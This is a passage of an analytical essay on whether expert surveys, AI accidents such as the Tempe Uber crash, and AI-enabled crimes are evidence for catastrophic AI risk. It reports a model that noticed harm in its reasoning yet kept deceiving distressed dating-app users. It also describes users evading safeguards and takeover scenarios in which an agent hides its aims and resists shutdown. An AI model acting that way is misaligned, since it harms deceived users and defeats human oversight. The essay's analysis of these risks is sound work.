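A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will lead to extinction and a 95% chance that criminals will use it to rob pensioners on a large scale. When asked what worries her most, she might well name the robberies, because they are almost certain, they have already begun, and she may know a victim. O'Donovan and colleagues would record her main worry as fraud, while Grace and colleagues would count her among those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Another researcher might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% but name it first because so much is at stake.

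Neither researcher is being inconsistent. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it would come and whether anyone else is dealing with it. Readers can't infer a probability from that worry without knowing how the person weighed these factors.

The two surveys reached different people, so the conflict could have come from the samples. But the same pattern appears within the sample that Grace and colleagues questioned. They asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These are some of the results:

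| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
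| A powerful AI system has the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe | More than 30% |

In Grace and colleagues' ranking of eleven worries, deepfakes came first and catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals came seventh, behind biased decisions. Yet the median researcher in the same survey gave extinction or a similar outcome a 5% or 10% chance. Most of the apparent conflict between the two surveys therefore comes from differences in their questions, though differences between the samples may account for some of it.

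This weakens the argument from expert worry in both directions. A headline that 86% of AI researchers have serious concerns about deepfakes doesn't support the idea that agents will seize power, since someone with Marcus's views could be among them. It would be equally mistaken to conclude that because only 3% named existential risk, the other 97% had considered and dismissed it. They named something else, and the question allowed only one answer. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to this mistake when they present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term risks. The figure does correct the impression that researchers talk about little else, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is small.

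If half of all AI researchers seriously believed that their field had a 10% chance of ending human control of the world, more than 12% would probably mention it when asked what worried them most. Some of them probably gave a number because they were asked for one in a survey, and had not thought about it much or acted on it since. Their numbers are weaker evidence than considered views would be.

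There is also a little evidence on whether researchers treat ordinary harms as a sign of catastrophe. Grace's team ran a very similar survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT. Over the next year, the public became familiar with AI and its failures, and researchers' estimate of when AI would have an even chance of surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad effects fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The later survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the original two had very similar views to the rest. Other things changed that year too, including government attention to AI, which had reassured some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration.

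### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Two-thirds of them were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

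Saying that "experts are concerned" can convey little about what they believe. Of the people surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated. Since the two figures total 120%, at least 20% of the group must have agreed with both statements. Campaigners on either side could quote the same person in support, though the two views are compatible. A structural engineer can believe both that engineers should think about collapsing bridges and that newspapers exaggerate how often bridges collapse.

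Field found two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. People in the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", thought that future AI systems would have no goals or drives of their own, that humans could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

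These clusters help explain why people can disagree about what the same fraud means. To someone who thinks of AI as a tool, Moratti's callers were just thieves with a more powerful tool. Someone who expects AI agents to have drives of their own worries more about the capability than the thieves, since an agent that wanted money could one day use the same voice. The fraud itself can't show which of them is right, so their shared worry gives no support to the belief about agents that only one of them holds.

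Field also asked people how well they knew the theory. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (His abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, but his detailed results show a higher share.) People who were more familiar with the ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

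He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, the doubts of many AI researchers would count for less, because those researchers would never have encountered the argument they doubt. That is possible, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

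A small experiment within the survey provides weak evidence against the explanation. Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shifts could have been due to chance. People can't learn a literature in under five minutes of reading, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the texts might have had a clearer effect. Some participants had also reached the idea without knowing its name, since half of the sample (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, far more than knew the term for the theory that predicts them.

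### When a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) gives much higher figures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. Each expert considered the risks they knew about from a list of 24, and divided 100 points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030. The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", assuming companies and governments carried on as they were.

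A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Other outcomes that counted included a global loss of privacy and a global collapse of democracy. With a definition this broad, the result is weaker evidence of a near-consensus that disaster is coming than it sounds.

A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is less than one eight-hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe used here, 10% of humanity. The financial threshold is even further from extinction. About a hundred thousand frauds the size of Moratti's would reach it without anybody dying, and the total would be roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some of the risks already cost more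 than that every year, so some ordinary harms would have counted as catastrophes before the study began. The same problem affects the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

The categories mix different causes as well. These are five of the risks to which the experts gave some of the highest chances of catastrophic harm:

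| Risk | If nothing changes | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI has dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| People use AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrates power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Developers compete and release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Only the fourth of these is specifically about misalignment. The top category covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, as long as it comes from an ability such as deception or cyberattack. An expert who expected criminals to use AI to shut down a continent's banks and one who expected an agent to escape from its developers could both have given it 20%. The 17% for misalignment also includes harm that doesn't involve a takeover, since a misaligned trading system could lose $100 billion.

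Combining the risks into a single probability would also be wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the combined chance. The categories also overlap. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either of the top two.

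Estimates of the risk may depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The tournaments also had different participants, so comparing their estimates with the 10% figures doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Even so, the 10% figures are not expert support for a global catastrophe as those tournaments defined it.

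The study gives some evidence for treating ordinary and extreme harms as connected. The experts thought competition between developers could lead to catastrophic harm by encouraging them to release unsafe systems, which is the kind of shared cause Krueger had in mind. They judged that developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for nearly all the risks, partly because people can use one model for fraud, propaganda and weapons. If they are right, making that model safer could reduce several kinds of harm at once. This is a good reason to tackle the harms together, but it does not show whether fraud makes catastrophe more likely.

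The panel's answers also confirm that how much a risk worries experts can differ from how severe they expect it to be. Each of the 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the category that best fits the bromide poisoning, ranked eighth of the 24 risks by concern but twentieth by expected severity.

### Who answers, and how the question shapes the answer

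Groups closer to the study of AI catastrophe tend to give higher estimates of its likelihood. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and an average of 34%. They have mostly chosen to work on the problem because they think it is serious, so their estimates aren't an independent check on whether it is. One reader of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas.

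Even this group's 25% estimate covers several kinds of disaster, not only those caused by rogue agents. Nearly three-quarters wanted the field to spend more on the danger that *people* would use AI to seize power, while on average they slightly favored spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The preference for spending less on misalignment may only mean that they thought it was already getting enough money.

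Public audiences can select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of one of Grace's extinction questions. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Some of the difference may come from changes to the wording and from two years of progress in AI, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

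Individual researchers are even easier to cherry-pick. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At the other extreme, Field cites the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who put it below 1%. Surveys are preferable mainly because anyone can find a distinguished researcher to support almost any estimate.

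The large surveys also have selection problems. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were about 4% of those invited. Grace and colleagues had a higher response rate, 15%. They paid participants and sent reminders. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on extinction would have less reason to respond. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so sceptics are unlikely to have quit when they saw the questions.

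Researchers who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, according to AI Impacts. This is the best evidence that the result did not come from researchers already worried about AI. The known gaps in the sample would bias the result in opposite directions. Women and people who took their first degree in Asia were both less likely to respond, but women expected less extreme outcomes, while those with a first degree from Asia gave higher estimates of the risk. These findings can't show what the 85% who did not respond think, but they make it hard to believe that the typical researcher's answer would be close to zero.

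A more serious problem is that the answers seem to depend on how the questions are worded. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the median was 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual made the mistake, but the same thing had happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. The researchers' answers about dates were also inconsistent. They saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

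Examples can have an even larger effect. In research by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they had seen the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once and involved members of the public, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. This reply is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers see more than a negligible risk, but it gives less support for a figure of 5% rather than, say, 1%.

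Other surveys of researchers found a similar range. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2%. They also cite Michael and colleagues, who asked 327 computational linguists in 2022 whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war; 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The question was about plausibility, not probability, and a person might well call a 5% chance implausible.

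These answers are also getting old, because both of the largest surveys of researchers took place before the agents of 2025 and 2026. Their publication dates make them look more recent than they are. Grace's team ran another survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Whether people who build AI are experts on its extreme risks

A survey of AI researchers is better evidence than a survey of the public only if the researchers know something relevant. They know how models are trained, which problems remain unsolved and how quickly the field has moved. This is relevant to whether a powerful agent might have unwanted goals. But whether such an agent could take over the world, or frighten governments into stopping it first, depends as much on armies, banks and politics. A specialist in image recognition has no special training in these subjects, and may have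 none in alignment theory either.

AI researchers, like everyone else, have had no feedback to correct their judgement about human extinction. Weather forecasters become good at estimating the chance of rain because they find out the next day whether it rained. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting.

AI researchers' forecasts have been far off even within their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which put such a solution in the 2040s at the earliest. But in November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported. The error shows that the median forecast of thousands of specialists can be wrong by decades, even on a question much closer to their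 work than extinction is. It gives sceptics little support, though, because AI advanced faster than the experts expected.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future. They argue that asking for a single probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field, and they cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step away. Their objection to false precision is sound, and their open question brought out worries that no list would have included. But it let people name only one worry, so they could not show how likely they thought the others were.

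AI Impacts gives a modest reason for surveying AI researchers anyway. The surveys show that some of them are worried about existential risk, which refutes the old claim that nobody in the field was. That claim would have been reassuring if true. Governments also have to make decisions that depend on guesses about the future, and well-informed people usually guess better than whoever is in charge. Expert testimony of this kind is a good answer to the claim that the danger is a fantasy of outsiders, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

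Anna, the imaginary forecaster who started at 5%, should barely change her estimate when she learns that most AI researchers worry about some harm from AI. She would expect them to worry about deepfakes and cybercrime whether or not agents were going to cause a catastrophe. Suppose she then learns that half of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment through a loss of control at 10% or more. If she thinks AI researchers have some insight into this risk, she might consider that finding 60% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 40% likely in one that isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and Bayes' rule raises her estimate to about 7.3%. If she thinks they have no insight, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 5%.

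Learning that few researchers name existential risk first could slightly lower her estimate that she is in the dangerous world. If she thought such a low number was 80% likely in the dangerous world and 90% likely in the safe one, her estimate would fall from 5% to about 4.5%.

As with the hundred frauds, Anna should not count each high estimate separately, because the researchers have read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments. If she has already allowed for those arguments in her 5%, she should react even less, because the researchers' agreement partly reflects evidence she has counted.

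## How AI accidents and AI-enabled crime happen, and what limits them

Records of real accidents and crimes are more direct evidence than researchers' worries, because they can show what caused a harm and what stopped it from growing. A small harm is a warning of a much larger one if a powerful agent would be subject to the same causes but not the same limits.

### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Turchin and Denkenberger use this crash to illustrate how the errors of many people combine into a disaster.

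The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had video of the operator and a detailed log from the driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

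| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
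| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it.

These errors used up the time in which the car could have stopped. With 3.9 seconds left before impact, the car was about 243 feet away. Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the system could brake, but even within those limits a car at that speed can stop in roughly 140 feet, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left plenty of room to stop.

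Uber's design then made things worse. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back from braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

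The operator was supposed to make up for all of this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

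It also listed failures by people who were not in the car. People who monitor a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Uber had done little to counter this. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed them. Arizona had no process for approving such tests on safety grounds. The woman had also taken drugs that can impair judgement, which may be why she crossed where she did.

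Several changes could have saved her, including a system that kept a record of her path or an operator who watched the road. None of the failures involved an aim of the system's own. It carried out the one-second pause as its designers had specified, but that design was bad for a pedestrian in the middle of a road at night.

### Whether driverless cars have become safer

If poor perception caused this death, better systems should cause fewer deaths. The best independent test is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, its cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

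The raw figures aren't comparable, because companies had to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore reviewed the companies' reports of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The 68% figure depends on these judgements and on just 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The results also varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

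Waymo's own figures cover a longer period. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, and the company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 if humans had been driving. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

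These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but much weaker evidence that the cars are getting safer each year. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. The reported rate has since risen, but the earlier figure is based on only about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, and Waymo has since moved into new cities with different traffic. The safest reading is that Waymo has kept its large advantage over human drivers as its mileage has grown many times over.

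Nobody can say the same of its competitors. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars that were serious enough to report to the police, but the researchers could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage.

The success of driverless cars is only slightly reassuring about catastrophe. The Uber car killed someone because it was bad at its task, but an agent that could take power from humanity would have to be far better than that car at predicting what people will do. Accidents caused by incompetence should become rarer as systems improve, while a takeover becomes possible only after systems improve a great deal. The crash rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence about the risk of a takeover.

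The failure of supervision is more relevant, because it did not depend on the machine being incompetent. Supervision may get worse as machines improve, since an operator who has seen ten thousand uneventful miles has less reason to look up than one who has to grab the wheel every hour. According to IIHS, drivers of ordinary cars with partial automation also grow tired of monitoring the system and trust it too much. Someone who approves the work of a reliable AI agent all day is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe. A company could also reduce supervision of any system it believed was working well, as Uber did when it removed the second operator.

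### What keeps accidents small

The crash in Tempe harmed one person because a car can hit only what is in front of it. People also knew about it at once; someone called the emergency services within about two minutes, and police arrived four minutes later. Investigators had enough data to find the faults, and Uber could correct them. Uber changed the software to keep an object's path after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. It also turned the Volvo's own safety systems back on, put a second operator in each car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. A brick path on the central reservation had looked like a place to cross, so the city replaced it with rocks.

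Most AI accidents so far have been limited because they happen in one place, somebody notices, engineers can fix the cause, and other people learn from it. Even minor harm can start this process. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The federal road-safety regulator opened its own inquiry into the collision in January 2026.

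None of these limits is guaranteed. All of Uber's test cars of that model ran the same software, so they all shared its faults. They did not all crash that night, because a crash also required a person in the road and an operator who was not looking. Uber therefore had a chance to fix the other cars after one death. People would have no such chance if many copies of a system failed at the same moment, for instance because they all reacted to the same event in a financial market. Such an accident could be very large even if no system had an unwanted aim.

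Accidents are not always visible either. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, and many people who take bad advice from a chatbot probably never tell a doctor. Learning from accidents can also be slow. Twenty months after the death in Tempe, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no process for approving tests. IIHS president David Harkey said in 2026 that the American system for collecting crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

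For a powerful agent, the most important limit is visibility, because people cannot repair or learn from a failure they do not know about. In the takeover scenario, the agent hides its aims until it is too late for anybody to correct them, so the process that followed the crash in Tempe would not protect people from it. The crash is evidence only that a company can weaken its safeguards while believing they are adequate, and that a government can allow this, not that such an agent will exist.

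### A fraud by video call

Different limits apply to crimes. On 24 March 2025, someone claiming to be the company's chief financial officer messaged the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore on WhatsApp and asked him to join a video conference about restructuring the firm's regional business. A supposed lawyer then phoned him, stressed that the project was confidential and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

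The next day he joined a Zoom meeting with what appeared to be the company's chief executive and other people. The criminals had created them with deepfake technology, which uses AI to imitate a person's face or voice. On 26 March, as instructed, he sent more than $499,000 from the company's account to another business account in Singapore, which the criminals controlled. They moved almost all the money to Hong Kong.

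On 27 March they asked for another $1.4 million, and he realised it was a scam. He alerted his bank, which told the police. By the next day the Hong Kong police had frozen the money there and the Singapore police had seized the remaining $5,000 or so, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

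AI's main contribution was the fake video meeting. The fraud also relied on false authority, secrecy and a bank account in somebody else's name, which are all much older than AI. The meeting mattered because a careful employee might have used a video call to check a suspicious message. Before deepfakes, a gang would have needed actors who looked like the company's executives to fake such a call.

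A similar fraud in Hong Kong the year before caused a loss about 50 times as large as the Singapore one. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that an employee made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million ($26 million), before anyone told the police in January 2024. Fortune (2024) identified the company as Arup, an engineering and design firm, and reported that the employee had been suspicious at first but had put his doubts aside. The most likely reason for the larger loss is that the victim kept paying for longer. There is no sign that the criminals had much better AI.

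Fraudsters have kept using this method despite publicity about these cases. In 2026 a victim in Singapore lost at least S$4.9 million ($3.8 million) after a Zoom call with deepfakes of senior officials, including Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, according to South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. People have to learn about fraud individually, whereas Uber could fix every car with one software correction.

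### How much cybercrime involves AI

People in the United States can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 put reported losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The total for 2022 was $10.3 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybercrime Losses Exceeded $10 Billion in 2022*, so reported losses doubled in the three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

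The FBI's figures do not support attributing the rise in losses to AI. The bureau first counted AI-assisted crime separately in its report for 2025, which recorded about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. These involved losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. Even if none of these crimes could have happened without AI, they would account for only about 8% of the increase since 2022. Losses were also growing quickly before ChatGPT, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021.

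The true share is probably higher. The FBI said its count might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who never finds out that a voice was cloned won't mention AI in the complaint, and a thief who uses a chatbot to fix an email's grammar leaves no obvious trace. The totals also miss the many victims who never report the crime. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, but we can't tell from the figures how much.

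Investment fraud, the largest category, cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, and the FBI linked $632 million of that to AI. Most of this fraud could have happened without AI, as it did for decades. The full $20.9 billion in losses is a poor measure of danger from AI because most of it is ordinary theft. Whether the upward trend can forecast larger losses depends on how small and large losses are related.

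### What limits crime

Crime has a human motive, usually money, which limits what criminals want to do. A thief needs victims who have savings, banks that transfer money and shops that accept it. A fraud that destroyed the banking system would ruin the people who committed it. Criminals therefore have reason to steal a lot from many people but little reason to cause a global catastrophe.

Criminals' need for profit also exposes them. In the Singapore case, the criminals had to move the money through banks, which could trace it, and they gave themselves away by asking for more. Competition limits them too, because gangs use the same tricks on the same potential victims. Each trick becomes less profitable as people hear about it and banks add checks.

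Police limit these crimes, but less than the Singapore case suggests. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 frauds in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58%, of the more than $1.1 billion that criminals had tried to steal in them. But the FBI received more than a million complaints that year, and the frozen money came to only about 3% of all reported losses. Banks and police can often recover money when a victim calls within a day or two, but total losses have kept growing.

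Some offenders are not after money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Its design avoided a legal requirement to obtain court orders. The need for profit did not limit this project, and the police were unlikely to stop it because the client was the state. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on other AI models inside the country, so the ban did not shut it down. This kind of misuse could do lasting damage to a society, but it still serves a human purpose, and a government that watches its people presumably wants them to survive.

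### Criminals who use agents

Criminals have begun to hand much of their work to autonomous agents. Anthropic found that in most of the hacking operations it described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one breach, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned in the year to March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise their AI systems rather than in technical skill.

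In one fraud, a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 fake dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio advertised the service as fully human and instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. It also hired about one real person for every three personas to do what the AI could not, such as live video calls.

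The model did not refuse to take part. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued in character. Some of these exchanges were with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress.

Anthropic's findings can't show how common such crimes are, because it chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also sees only what people do with its own products, and it has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. Its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, played no part in the hacking or the dating-app fraud, either because their safeguards worked or because the criminals didn't need these models. The only misuse Anthropic describes that involved either model was one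 case of illicit distillation, in which another developer secretly collects a model's answers to train its own.

Some of what these crimes reveal would also apply to a powerful agent. In Häggström's takeover scenario, an AI without robots has to persuade or deceive people into acting for it. The dating apps are evidence that existing models can keep up a deception with thousands of people at once, and the hacking cases are evidence that agents can break into companies with little human help. An agent with harmful aims could use both abilities. Institutions would still be slow, and safeguards would still be weak, since a model that can recognise harm in its reasoning and continue anyway is not a reliable check, whoever gives the orders.

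The dating personas lied because the studio told them to, and they would have stopped if the studio had closed its apps. The system was pursuing its customer's aim, if anything too obediently, so this was not misalignment as defined here, even though its developer would have objected. This differs from cases where agents break instructions when nobody wants them to.

Anna put the risk of a catastrophe from autonomous agents at 5% before she read about the dating apps. If she had doubted that AI could deceive so many people, she could reasonably raise her estimate a little. If she already believed that it could, she has learned something about criminals but almost nothing about agents' aims.

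### Mass murder with the help of AI

The argument that crime limits itself doesn't apply to a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible, because he doesn't need a profit and may not care about surviving. If AI gave such a person the knowledge to make a biological weapon, his crime could become a global catastrophe.

This is a serious objection, and developers treat the danger as real. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of its current models, and it has put stronger restrictions on the most capable of them as a precaution.

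Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons. All the scientists had evaded its ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and none is known to be a terrorist. In one case, its safeguards restricted a researcher working on a dangerous virus to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In others, the safeguards let most of the work through, because they screen for known weapons and cannot reliably determine what a scientist intends. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers with links to certain governments want to use these models and regularly evade its controls, not as a sign that an attack is imminent. One platform that sold access to such researchers was operating again within days of a ban.

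A rise in what unskilled criminals can do with AI should make people somewhat more worried about terrorists. If agents let an unskilled thief do what used to take a skilled team, it becomes more plausible that AI could also help an unskilled killer. The comparison is far from exact, because a hacker can do everything on a computer, while a person who makes a biological weapon has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory.

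But this conclusion is about people. A terrorist attack would have a human motive and need an AI that did what its user asked, whereas the takeover scenario requires an AI that pursues aims nobody gave it. A model that always obeyed its user would avoid the takeover problem but make the terrorism problem worse. Checking customers' identities and refusing to give dangerous information could stop a terrorist, but they would do little about an agent whose own aims were the danger. The risk of AI-assisted terrorism therefore doesn't show that agents will seek power, even if it is the larger of the two risks.

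People who see one continuous problem can still make two good points. First, an estimate of the total chance that AI will contribute to a catastrophe should include evidence about crime, because deaths from terrorism count as much as deaths from a takeover. Second, an agent with its own aims would also have the dangerous knowledge that AI could give a criminal. A convincing demonstration that AI could guide a novice through making a weapon would therefore be evidence about what a hostile agent could do, though not about whether an agent would become hostile.

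A single event could also combine the two dangers. A person might instruct an agent to do as much damage as possible and then leave it to run. The motive would be human, but if the agent could copy itself and resist being switched off, arresting the person would not end the attack. Estimating that risk requires evidence about both criminals' intentions and whether agents can escape control.

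## Whether many small harms predict a global one

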